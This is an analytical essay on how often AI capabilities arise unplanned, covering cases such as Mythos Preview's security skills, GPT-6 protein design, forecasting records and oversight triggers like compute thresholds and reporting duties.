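Anthropic says it didn't explicitly train the model to find and exploit flaws. *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of the programme for partners, attributes the ability to skill at reasoning and at "agentic" coding, in which a model carries out a long programming job by itself. In *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, Beren Millidge says he thinks it more likely that Anthropic added attack and defence tasks to the model's reinforcement learning, but he calls this highly speculative and says he has no inside information.

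Millidge's main evidence is the pattern of the scores. Mythos Preview improved enormously at security, substantially at software engineering, and less at most other things. In his experience, a larger model trained on more text gets moderately better at everything, while a sharp rise in one skill usually means somebody trained for it. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of the AI industry, drew a similar conclusion. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* quotes him as saying the model was "tuned to particular things" and wasn't even better at biology than the last one.

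The pattern fits Millidge's explanation, but it also fits Anthropic's, because steady improvement at each step of an attack can produce a sudden rise in complete successes. In AISI's simulation, for example, the average number of steps completed rose by about 38%, from 16 to 22, while complete attacks went from none to three in ten attempts. A model that had only become better and more persistent at programming might well produce scores like these.

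The model's general scores also rose faster. Anthropic combined hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and found that its models were improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it divided the trend. The result also depends on which benchmarks are included, and few of them were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview well. After interviewing its researchers, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to advances made by them rather than by AI. It told outside reviewers more about those advances but did not make the details public. Something besides security training therefore probably contributed to the model's improvement, though security training may have contributed too.

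Millidge also argues that hacking is almost ideal for reinforcement learning. A model can practise on a vast amount of free software, and a computer can check whether an attack worked far more easily than it can devise one. Anthropic already had suitable practice environments from its work on coding, as well as security tests from its safety work that it could have turned into training tasks. All of this is plausible and shows that Anthropic could have trained the model this way, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic did.

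Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5 is the strongest reason to doubt that a later, larger model's ability to find flaws was simply a by-product. By October 2025 the company was training a model to find and fix flaws, and it said it would keep improving the skills defenders need. Some of that work probably carried over to the larger model, which was released six months later. If it did, then finding flaws was a target of training, even if other factors also contributed to the ability.

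Anthropic said it had deliberately avoided training Sonnet 4.5 to exploit flaws, but exploitation is where Epoch AI found the clearest jump. Finding flaws and exploiting them are closely connected skills, since one way to check that a flaw is real is to exploit it. Training a model to find and fix flaws could therefore have made it better at attacks without anyone setting that as a goal. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* found similar side effects in much smaller models.

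This middle explanation seems the most likely, though no outsider can confirm it. If it is right, "did not explicitly train" would be true of exploitation but only loosely true of finding flaws. It would also mean that Anthropic did not seek Mythos Preview's most dangerous ability but had good reason to expect some of it. The company had already thought about exploitation carefully enough to keep it out of an earlier model's training.

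Anthropic has an interest in how people see this, because a company that had trained a model to break into computers would face harder questions than one that discovered its model could do so. Millidge's explanation is more worrying for everyone else, because if the ability came from a set of training tasks, other developers could build similar tasks and train existing models on them. He expected openly available models to reach a similar level within a year. If they do, that won't settle which explanation is right, because they could also get there through general progress in coding.

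### Protein design by GPT-6

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code. Biologists usually use specialised models for this. OpenAI had the models design small proteins that attach to a chosen target, create new sequences for proteins with a given three-dimensional shape, and redesign the parts of antibodies that bind to their targets. According to UA.News' summary of a report in *Nature*, laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets, and about 11% of the designs bound. Specialised models helped supply some of the sequences and choose which candidates to test.

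OpenAI calls the ability "intrinsic", which describes a skill the general model itself has. But developers can train a general model for a particular skill, so this ability may or may not have been planned.

There is some reason to think OpenAI wanted GPT-6 to be good at protein design. The company also makes GPT-Rosalind, a model built for life sciences research. *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* describes an update that combined the coding skills of GPT-5.5 with greater strength in medicinal chemistry and genomics. GPT-Rosalind left preview in September 2026, about ten weeks before the protein results. OpenAI was therefore deliberately training models for biology while GPT-6 was in development or soon to appear. If it used any of the same material or tasks for GPT-6, protein design was at least partly a target.

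The laboratory work doesn't settle the question either. Making and testing proteins takes time and money, so somebody at OpenAI must already have suspected that the models could design them. That suspicion could have come from a training plan, or from a biologist who tried a few prompts and got promising answers.

### Anthropic's cryptography results

A model made the cryptography findings of 2026 while people were using it, so whether anyone was looking for them is a separate question from whether anyone trained the model to be good at cryptography.

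In July, Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. The model Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a method of signing digital documents designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after publication, according to PostQuantum.com.

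Given how much was spent on HAWK, the researcher was almost certainly looking for a weakness, even without knowing what it would be or whether there was one. The finding may still have been an advance that had not been forecast, given how long the experts had looked.

On 30 November Anthropic followed this with four papers by an internal Claude model on lattice problems, which underlie many quantum-resistant systems. One paper presents a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems, *The Record* reported. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack does not break the current US standards. The mixed results suggest that Anthropic was broadly investigating how secure these systems are and would have welcomed a proof of safety as much as an attack. If so, an attack was one of the results it was looking for, though perhaps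 not the one it expected.

How the models became good enough at cryptography is less clear. Anthropic's April statement about Mythos Preview concerned finding and exploiting flaws in software, but breaking a signature scheme depends much more on mathematics. Companies train models heavily on mathematics because a computer can check many of the answers. That training could easily produce skill at cryptography without anyone intending it, but Anthropic also has an obvious reason to want models that can test the systems protecting its customers' data.

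### Assigning the cases

In the table, "found later" means a model already had an ability when somebody discovered how to bring it out. "Targeted" means the people who produced the ability or finding were aiming for it, even if the result was better or came earlier than they expected. A question mark means the evidence could reasonably support a different type.

| Case | What the developers were aiming at | What appeared | Evidence of intent | Type |
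|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment neuron, 2017 | A network that learns sentiment without labels | Nearly all of it in one unit | Good: stated in the paper | Targeted ability, unplanned form |
| Transformer, 2017 | Better translation | A design that other teams used for almost everything | Good: stated in the paper, with plans for wider use | Targeted, with unforecast reach |
| GPT-2's French, 2019 | A model that does many tasks in English | Weak translation from French | Very good: developers had filtered out other languages | Unplanned |
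| GPT-3 learning from examples, 2020 | Stronger learning from prompts | The same, at a useful level | Good: the paper describes it as a hypothesis to test | Targeted |
| GPT-3's simple programs, 2020 | A general language model | Short working programs | Fair: developers' recollection a year later | Unplanned |
| Chain-of-thought prompting, 2022 | Better reasoning without further training | Large gains from a change of prompt | Good: the model itself stayed the same | Found later |
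| Grokking, 2022 | Networks that learn arithmetic | Understanding long after memorisation | Fair: an interview describes the accident | Unplanned finding |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5's security skills, 2025 | Finding and fixing flaws | The same | Very good: Anthropic named the skills and assigned a team | Targeted |
| Mythos Preview finding flaws, 2026 | Better coding and reasoning, and probably security | A modest or unclear improvement on earlier models | Mixed: Anthropic's denial, but a record of training for it | Targeted (?) |
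| Mythos Preview exploiting flaws, 2026 | Better coding and reasoning | A jump of about seven months ahead of trend | Weak: Anthropic's statement against Millidge's inference | Unplanned (?), and unforecast |
| GPT-6 protein design, 2026 | A general-purpose model, perhaps with biology in mind | Designed proteins that bind to their targets | Weak: OpenAI was also building a biology model | Targeted (?) |
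| The HAWK attack, 2026 | Weaknesses in cryptography | An attack that experts had missed | Fair: the cost and length of the search | Targeted finding; training aim unknown |
| Lattice results, 2026 | Probably a general study of lattice security | One attack and three results supporting security | Weak: inferred from the mixture of results | Targeted finding (?); training aim unknown |

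## Estimating the unplanned share of AI progress

Nobody appears to have counted how much of AI's progress was unplanned. Nahm, Murciano-Goroff and colleagues (2023) point out in *Serendipity in Science* that most research on serendipity in science is conceptual or based on case studies. Their own study is an exception, but it is not about AI. It uses a change in cataloguing rules, mostly in the 1980s, that moved some journals to new shelves in North American university libraries, where scientists came across titles they had not been looking for. The study helps show which scientists make use of chance encounters, but not how often discoveries were unintended.

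*Sci-Reasoning* (Liu, Harmon and Zhang, 2026) is the closest thing to a count of unplanned advances in AI. It sorts 3,819 papers selected for special presentation at three leading machine-learning conferences by how the researchers arrived at their main idea. In the largest of the 15 categories, with 24.2% of the papers, researchers diagnosed a specific limitation and recast the problem to suit better methods. No category covers accidents or unexpected findings.

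This is poor evidence that accidents are rare. Liu and colleagues had a language model reconstruct the history of each idea from the finished paper, and they asked it to explain why the work was "a natural next step". A model that follows this instruction will tend to make accidents look planned. The study also left out technical reports, which companies often use to describe new models.

### What a count would need

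A fair count has to start from a list of advances that were not chosen for being surprising. Of the 13 famous cases from the sentiment neuron to the lattice results, four were unplanned or probably unplanned, but this isn't a fair count because several of the 13 are famous for having surprised people. *Predictable serendipity* avoids this problem in the wider history of science by selecting discoveries for their importance.

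*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides a usable list of AI methods. It covers 36 pretraining innovations, selected because the developers of two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had used them. The list omits post-training and any methods that closed companies keep secret. It also over-represents the two developers' own work, since companies tend to cite themselves. Five of the 17 innovations listed for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek.

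Abilities are harder to list than methods, and they matter more for oversight. People write a test only after they have thought of the ability, so a list built from existing tests would be biased toward abilities people had already considered. Drawing tasks at random from a catalogue of what people do at work would reduce this bias, though it would still miss anything that no person does.

The count also requires evidence of what developers were aiming for, written before they saw the result. Some sciences get this from preregistration. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) describes how researchers put their hypotheses and methods on a public, time-stamped record before they begin, then report any departures when they publish. Those reports would come close to providing the count.

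Machine learning has few such records. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) mentions several workshops at major conferences that accepted only preregistered work. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) reports interviews with people who build predictive models, all of whom saw some obstacle to using preregistration widely. One stopped worrying after realising that the work they had in mind was exploratory, so preregistration was not meant for it. But unplanned advances seem most likely in exploratory work, so a count based on preregistered studies would probably be too low.

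Companies have better evidence in their own files, such as dated training plans, the tasks they used in reinforcement learning, and the tests they scheduled before training began. An outside auditor could compare these with the finished model without publishing them.

Finally, anyone estimating the unplanned share needs a rule for how to count later work that builds on an accident. Barnett's list does not trace where each innovation came from. Liu and colleagues identified five to ten main predecessors for each paper, which someone could use to trace how later work built on earlier work.

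This example of a count of abilities uses invented numbers. A company writes down 40 skills it wants its next model to improve at. Outside testers who haven't seen the list draw 200 tasks at random from a broad catalogue, and find that the new model is much better than the last one at 60 of them. Judges then match 45 of the 60 to something on the company's list. The other 15 are unplanned, so the unplanned share of the improvements is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 37%. But if the company's list included "general reasoning", the judges might match all 60, and the unplanned share would be zero.

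### The drug rules applied to AI

Some of the drug counts included only direct accidents, others also included their derivatives, and the NIH study counted any departure from the stated aim. Applying these three rules to AI gives a much wider range of estimates.

Direct accidents are probably a small share of Barnett's 36 methods. Thirteen are faster ways of doing mathematically equivalent calculations, and their inventors were almost certainly trying to make the calculations faster. Two more are scaling laws, which came from experiments designed to find them. Somebody would have to check the history of the other 21. Accidents would make up 19% of the whole list if a third of those were accidents, and zero if none were.

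Under the second rule, the unplanned share depends almost entirely on how we classify the transformer, because it and the methods that came after it make up 34 of the 36. The transformer was targeted if we judge it by its inventors' aims. But someone could argue that its later uses were unplanned, and that the methods developed for those uses therefore descend from an unplanned advance. This could raise the share as high as 94%, although some of the later methods, such as the general training procedure AdamW, don't really descend from the transformer. No single drug affects the medical figures nearly as much.

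The third rule can include nearly everything. Byte-pair encoding, which splits text into tokens, is on Barnett's list because of its role in today's language models, but it comes from a 2016 paper about translating rare words. General-purpose models are an even more extreme case. Suppose there are 1,000 skills that a developer isn't aiming for, and its model has an independent 1% chance of gaining each one. The chance that it gains at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. Even with a 0.1% chance per skill, the figure is 63%. So unless developers aim for every possible skill, almost every large model will probably gain at least one that its developer wasn't aiming for.

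| Rule | Medicine | AI | What the AI figure depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct accidents | 5.8% of drugs | Perhaps 0% to 19% of Barnett's 36 methods | The unchecked history of 21 methods |
| Accidents and their descendants | 24.1% of drugs | From about the same up to 94% of the methods | Whether the transformer counts as unplanned |
| Any departure from the stated aim | 70% of papers from NIH grants | Nearly every general-purpose model | How broadly the developer words its aim |

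### More computing or better algorithms

Another approach is to estimate how much progress came from inputs that companies planned. Companies buy data centres deliberately, so one might count growth in computing as the planned part of progress and the rest as possibly unplanned.

Researchers compare better methods with increased computing by measuring how much computing the methods save. If a new method lets a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the computing, its compute-equivalent gain is 10. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.8 times a year. The paper's own reconstruction gives a total of 3,360 times, or about 2.1 times a year. Meanwhile, the computing used to train notable models grew about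 4.1 times a year.

The two effects multiply, so we can compare their logarithms. If methods improve by a factor of *s* each year, their share of the combined growth is log *s* ÷ (log *s* + log 4.1).

| Estimate | Yearly gain from better methods and data | Share of combined growth |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, low end | 2 times | 33% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | 34% |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8 times | 42% |
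| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 62% |
| Epoch AI, high end | 50 times | 73% |

The Epoch AI figures come from its newsletter post *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose author puts an 80% chance on the true value being between 2 and 50. Unlike the other two estimates, the figures include post-training. According to the post, capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which would make the recent share from better methods and data higher than the table shows.

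The split also depends on what researchers compare new models with. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. As developers train these models with more computing, their efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, the main design before the transformer, but not at all compared with ordinary transformers.

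This happens because some methods help more at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues trained small LSTMs and transformers and found that the transformer's advantage widened as they used more computing. They estimate that the advantage was about 77-fold with the computing available in 2017 and several hundredfold by 2023. Much of the apparent progress from new ideas may therefore have come from one old idea, the transformer, becoming more useful as computing budgets grew. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favoured large scales, and models an extreme case in which better algorithms don't help until developers have enough computing to run them.

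The switch to transformers accounts for 72% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed, measured on a logarithmic scale. Another 16% came from what they call Chinchilla rebalancing, a better way of dividing computing power between making a model larger and training it on more text. These figures depend on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ operations, while the conclusions extend to 10²³.

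Better data may have mattered more than either change since 2019. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) trained small models with every combination of yearly training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times more efficient, compared with 3.7 times for newer recipes. People choose and filter training data deliberately, often by checking which text improves test scores, so the progress from data looks mostly planned.

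But such measurements can miss some gains in capability. In Patel and Han's results, models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents, did worse than models trained on an older set of web pages. Patel and Han suggest that much of the Pile was of little use for their ten tests, which are mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. Models trained on it may well have learned more about code or law, but the tests would not have measured that.

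Developers plan the growth in computing but may not plan what a model learns from it. GPT-3's ability to write simple programs came from a large training run that OpenAI had planned and paid for. Better methods can be just as deliberate as bigger budgets, and neither share in the table measures how much progress was unplanned.

### Fast progress towards a known target

Unforecast advances are easier to count than unplanned ones, but the two are not the same. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of it and frontier models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz, and 100% on a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models.

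That is a large rise in eight months, but it was progress on a published benchmark. OpenAI may not have trained the model on similar puzzles, in which case the skill could have come from general improvement. Even so, researchers knew to watch for this ability and had a test ready before the models could pass it.

Forecasters have often underestimated progress of this kind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on predictions made in 2022 by subject experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events. These are the average probabilities each group gave to what later happened:

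| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

All four results came from well-known tests or contests. Most of them could reasonably count as unforecast advances, but probably none were unplanned. Faster general progress would raise all four scores, so the results may reflect one forecasting mistake rather than four separate ones.

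*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes similar errors in forecasting contests that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023. Scores on tests such as MATH were at the far upper end of what forecasters had thought possible. By the second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but superforecasters' were still too low.

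A more recent example is the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a Forecasting Research Institute survey, experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2027, and 20% by 2030. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, in November 2026. An event with a 10% chance will sometimes happen, so this alone doesn't show the experts were wrong. The advance also doesn't count as unplanned, since the prize had been on offer for 25 years when they made their forecasts.

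Some forecasters overestimated progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace predicted in their own scenario, AI 2027, a figure they later revised to about 75%. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. Experts had also underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Whether an advance counts as early therefore depends on whose forecast it is compared with.

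Forecasting errors don't measure the unplanned share because people can only forecast abilities that someone has already named. These studies would leave out any advance that nobody had thought of.

### How far medicine is a guide

There is no count for AI, but there is some reason to borrow the figures for drugs. A drug can affect parts of the body its makers weren't thinking about, much as training a model on one subject can change its performance on others. In both fields, people outside the original team often notice a new use, and developers then pursue it on purpose, as Pfizer did with sildenafil and OpenAI did with programming.

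The biggest difference from AI is that a drug usually has a narrow purpose. Regulators approve it for particular conditions, and historians can usually check patents, trial records and published papers to see what its makers were testing it for. A company building a better general-purpose model has no comparably narrow target, so almost any new ability can be described as intended. This tends to make the unplanned share look smaller in AI than it would in medicine.

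Testing for overlooked uses is much easier in AI than in medicine. A new use for a drug needs new clinical trials, so nobody can check every drug on the market this way, but anyone who still has an old language model can try a new prompt on it in an afternoon. Researchers could test a set of old models with today's prompts and tools and count the abilities the original testers missed.

Retesting can be expensive, however. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that automatically marked tests can overstate or understate what a model can do, and that long, realistic tasks are needed as well. They spent about $1,000 having an AI agent build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. Developing the app cost about $25, and nearly all the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had approved it. An Anthropic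 experiment in which Claude agents built a compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run, cost about $20,000.

Tests like these are also hard to repeat, because an agent that uses the internet will find different information a year later. And they can show only that an ability existed, not whether the developer wanted it.

Another difference is that some drugs, such as esketamine, gained a new use only after decades, while companies now replace their leading models within months. People may move on from a model before finding everything it could do, which would make a count of late discoveries too low. But millions of people can try things with a popular model at once, far more than the doctors watching for odd effects from most drugs.

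Some of these differences raise the figure and others lower it, and nobody has measured by how much. There is no good reason to expect the unplanned share of AI progress to be close to 3.7%, 5.8% or any other figure for drugs.

### What range the evidence allows

Existing estimates give a rough range for the unplanned share of one part of AI progress, the gains in pretraining efficiency up to 2023. The transformer and Chinchilla rebalancing together account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed. The researchers behind both were looking for better ways to build or train models. If both count as targeted, accidents can explain at most the other 12%. Ho and colleagues estimate a larger total gain, which leaves more unexplained and would raise the maximum to 28%.

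The true share under this strict rule is probably well below either ceiling, because much of the remaining progress also came from deliberate engineering. But counting the transformer as unplanned, because its inventors had translation in mind, would add 72 percentage points to Gundlach and colleagues' 12% and raise that ceiling to 84%.

The evidence doesn't support a range for the unplanned share of new abilities, which are what overseers most need to know about. No agreed list of new abilities exists to use as a denominator, and companies rarely publish their goals for a model before training it. Reinforcement learning may have made new abilities more deliberate than they were in GPT-3's day, but its side effects could also have produced more unplanned ones. GPT-2's French and GPT-3's simple programs were unplanned, so the share is above zero, and nothing published so far rules out a large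 one.

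## What can trigger a review

Some AI abilities appear without anyone aiming for them, so it matters what triggers a review. A review may start because of what researchers say they are trying to do, their work with something on a list, their use of a large amount of some resource, or what they found. Governments have used such triggers for decades in chemistry, biology and medicine, and some of the best-known cases involved results that nobody was looking for.

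### Tabun and the duty to report

In December 1936 Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company IG Farben, was looking for new insecticides when he made the first nerve agent, later called tabun. A few weeks later, he and an assistant were accidentally exposed to a small amount. Their pupils shrank and they had trouble breathing.

Jonathan Tucker describes what followed in *War of Nerves* (2006), a history of nerve agents. A 1935 decree required Germans to report inventions of possible military importance, so the army learned of tabun in 1937. Schrader demonstrated it in Berlin, and the army classified the work. Germany made thousands of tonnes of tabun during the Second World War but never used it in battle.

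The other triggers would not have led to a review of tabun. Schrader's stated aim was to kill insects, no list could include a compound that didn't exist yet, and he was working with laboratory amounts. The decree covered his discovery because it applied to what people found, regardless of what they were looking for.

A rule like this depends on the discoverer recognising the result. That was easy for Schrader, who had felt the effects himself, but it would have been harder if the compound had gone untested. The outcome also depends on who receives the report. The German government wanted new weapons, so the reporting rule worked as intended and made the discovery more dangerous.

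### A ban that covers unknown chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers chemicals that nobody had made when diplomats negotiated it. Under its general purpose criterion, in Article II, every toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities are "consistent with such purposes". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine and protection against chemical weapons.

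The Chemical Weapons Convention has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine much of what governments must declare and inspectors can visit. The convention bans the use of toxic chemicals as weapons whether or not they are listed. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent, which was illegal even though the Novichok family was not on the schedules. Member states added Novichok agents to the schedules in 2019, and the change took effect the next year.

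If a chemist discovered something like tabun today while looking for insecticides, the general purpose criterion would apply to it immediately. The chemist could legally keep a small sample for research but not fill shells with it. But the criterion wouldn't require the chemist to tell anyone about the discovery. Factories have to declare production of unscheduled chemicals only once it reaches tens or hundreds of tonnes a year.

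The criterion therefore makes it illegal to misuse an unplanned discovery but does little to bring the discovery to anyone's attention. Similarly, a law against using AI to break into computers applies to every future model but gives the authorities no information about which models can do it.

### The mousepox experiment

Ronald Jackson and colleagues in Australia were trying to engineer a mousepox virus that would make mice infertile, because mice periodically overrun farms there. In 2001 they reported in the *Journal of Virology* that one of the altered viruses instead killed mice of a strain that normally resists the disease, including some they had recently vaccinated. Mousepox doesn't infect people, but it is related to smallpox, and the paper started a long argument about whether scientists should publish such findings.

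A reviewer who looked only at the declared aim would have seen a pest-control project. The virus would also have caused little alarm, since it was harmless to humans.

Others thought the team should have seen the result coming. Later that year, Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs published a letter in the same journal titled "Creation of Killer Poxvirus Could Have Been Predicted", based on what immunologists already knew. If they were right, the lethal virus was unplanned but foreseeable. Many rules ask researchers to report dangers they can reasonably anticipate, and this dispute shows how much such a rule depends on the researchers' expertise. A team focused on fertility may not ask the questions that would occur to an immunologist.

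### US rules on dual-use biology

Dual-use research is work with a legitimate purpose that someone else could use to do harm. In *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), a committee of the US National Research Council discussed the mousepox paper, among other cases, and recommended extra review for seven kinds of experiment, such as those that would show how to make a vaccine ineffective. Because this list describes outcomes instead of materials, it can cover organisms that nobody has thought to name.

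A 2012 US government policy combined the two kinds of list. It required special oversight for research that involved one of 15 named agents and toxins and could be expected to have one of seven effects. Mousepox was not among the 15, so the policy would not have covered an American laboratory that repeated the Australian experiment with federal money, even after it got the same result.

A 2014 policy for universities and other institutions covered unexpected results in research on the named agents. It applied to work that produced one of the seven effects, as well as work that was meant to, or could reasonably be expected to, produce one. A scientist who got such a result had to refer it to a review committee at the institution. The institution had 30 days after the review to notify the funding agency. If the committee found the research to be of concern, the institution had 90 days to draft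 a plan for managing the risk.

In May 2024 the White House issued a new policy with a much longer list of agents. It also covered work that could make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic, and required researchers to keep assessing their projects after funding was awarded. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace it. Until the new policy was ready, the order also suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a disease-causing agent more harmful or more transmissible. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy.

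The order defines this research as work that could have significant consequences for society and would "seek or achieve" any of seven outcomes. The word "achieve" means that accidental results count too. Because the definition has no list of agents, a result like the mousepox one would plausibly fall under it, though officials would have to decide whether the consequences were significant enough. In June 2025 the NIH asked the institutions it funds to search their projects for any that met the definition.

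Even a rule that covers accidental results can take effect only after they occur. Suspending a grant stops the next experiment, but by then the laboratory already has the virus and knows how to make it.

### Approving a drug for one use

Medicine regulators review every new drug before sale, whatever its makers hope it will do. In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Carpenter (2024) calls this approval regulation. A company must run experiments on its product, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow its sale.

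The FDA approves a drug for stated conditions, but American doctors may legally prescribe it for others, which is called off-label use. In a 2006 article in *Archives of Internal Medicine*, David Radley, Stan Finkelstein and Randall Stafford estimated that 21% of the 2001 drug use they studied was off-label, and that most of that off-label use had little or no scientific support. The same year, Harold DeMonaco, Ayfer Ali and Eric von Hippel examined 143 new uses for drugs that the FDA had approved in 1998. Practising clinicians had discovered 57% of these uses.

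Approval by stated use restricts a company's advertising claims much more than it restricts how people use the product. Pfizer ran new trials of sildenafil because it wanted to sell the drug for erectile dysfunction. If the drug had already been on the market for angina, doctors could have prescribed it for erectile dysfunction without asking the FDA.

This works reasonably well in medicine, partly because a safety trial remains useful when a drug is put to a new use. A drug that damages the liver will probably do so whether the patient takes it for angina or something else. Carpenter points out that drug regulators also usually know what to look for. The number of things that could go wrong is manageable in practice, though infinite in theory, and there are established ways to estimate the risk of each.

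He doubts that either condition holds for frontier AI. The regulated product would be hard to define because a model, unlike a molecule, changes when it is given new tools. No one can assign sensible probabilities to harms that no one has imagined. He still thinks governments could try parts of the approach and learn from the results.

A change in stated use would be a particularly weak trigger for reviewing a general-purpose model. If a company declared that its model was for "general assistance", almost nothing would count as a new use. If it declared a narrow use, such as programming, users could still ask for help with anything else, and regulators might learn very little about the model's abilities in biology from tests done for programming. A review before release would need to cover much more than the declared use.

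### How a compute threshold works

A compute threshold avoids the question of purpose altogether. It applies once a developer uses more than a set number of operations to train a model, and several AI laws set that number at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. Developers can estimate the total before they start, because training an ordinary language model takes roughly six operations for each parameter and token:

computing ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

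Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is between the two thresholds. An inspector could check this figure against the hardware. At 400 trillion useful operations a second each, 25,000 chips would finish the training in about three weeks.

Neither calculation depends on what the developer wants the model to do. A model meant to write poetry counts the same as one meant to break into computers if both are the same size and learn from the same amount of text. OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3, so a threshold of 10²³ would have triggered a review of it in 2020, although nobody had trained it to write programs. The reviewers would still have had to think of testing it on programming.

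Unlike a duty to report results, a compute threshold can apply before anyone knows what a model can do. It is also fairly hard to cross without noticing, because a company knows when it is spending hundreds of millions of dollars on chips.

### What a compute threshold misses

The computing needed for a given ability keeps falling. Suppose an ability takes 10²⁶ operations today. If training becomes 2.1 times more efficient each year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimated for recent progress in methods, a developer could produce the same ability in three years with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. At Epoch AI's best guess of 10 times a year, 10²³ would be enough. A regulator could keep lowering the computing threshold for review, but a lower threshold would cover many more developers, most of them making models that are no longer remarkable.

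Anthropic's recent figures suggest that this is already a practical problem. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports co-founder Sam McCandlish's disclosure that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, far fewer than outsiders had assumed.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning and calls it bad news for treaties that would rely on monitoring computing. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Mythos, to have used more. Nesov's reading is reasonable, but it means that outsiders cannot tell whether a threshold of 10²⁶ would have covered the model with the most surprising ability of the year.

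A model's abilities can also improve after training. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, divide these improvements into three main types. One comes from letting a model use more computation while it works on an answer. They cite a technique that raised a Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters to the level of OpenAI's o3-mini, a much stronger reasoning model.

Another type comes from the tools people build around the model. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, for example, gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first AI agent based on such a model to find a previously unknown security flaw. Outside groups have since built similar systems. Such a design costs little compared with training a new model, and others can easily copy it once someone publishes it.

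The third type comes from giving a model something its developer never had, such as classified data or specialised equipment. Goemans and colleagues admit that outsiders can hardly measure this, but they cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would.

In all three cases, total training compute stays the same. A user may discover an ability that the developer didn't intend or find, and the threshold won't detect it. Goemans and colleagues want to keep checks on models, but they think developers should ask what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time. They also want oversight of the systems built on models and the cloud services that run them. Cloud providers could see someone using an unusual amount of computing, though they might not know why.

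### Limiting how well a model predicts text

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed measuring what training produces instead of how much computing goes into it. Jakub Pachocki made the scientific case on 22 November for common limits based on perplexity. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the pretraining loss, and a lower value means better predictions. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

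*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a plan in which developers would promise not to go beyond each limit until they understood their models well enough and had better ways to monitor them. They would also agree on common tests and check each other's safety claims.

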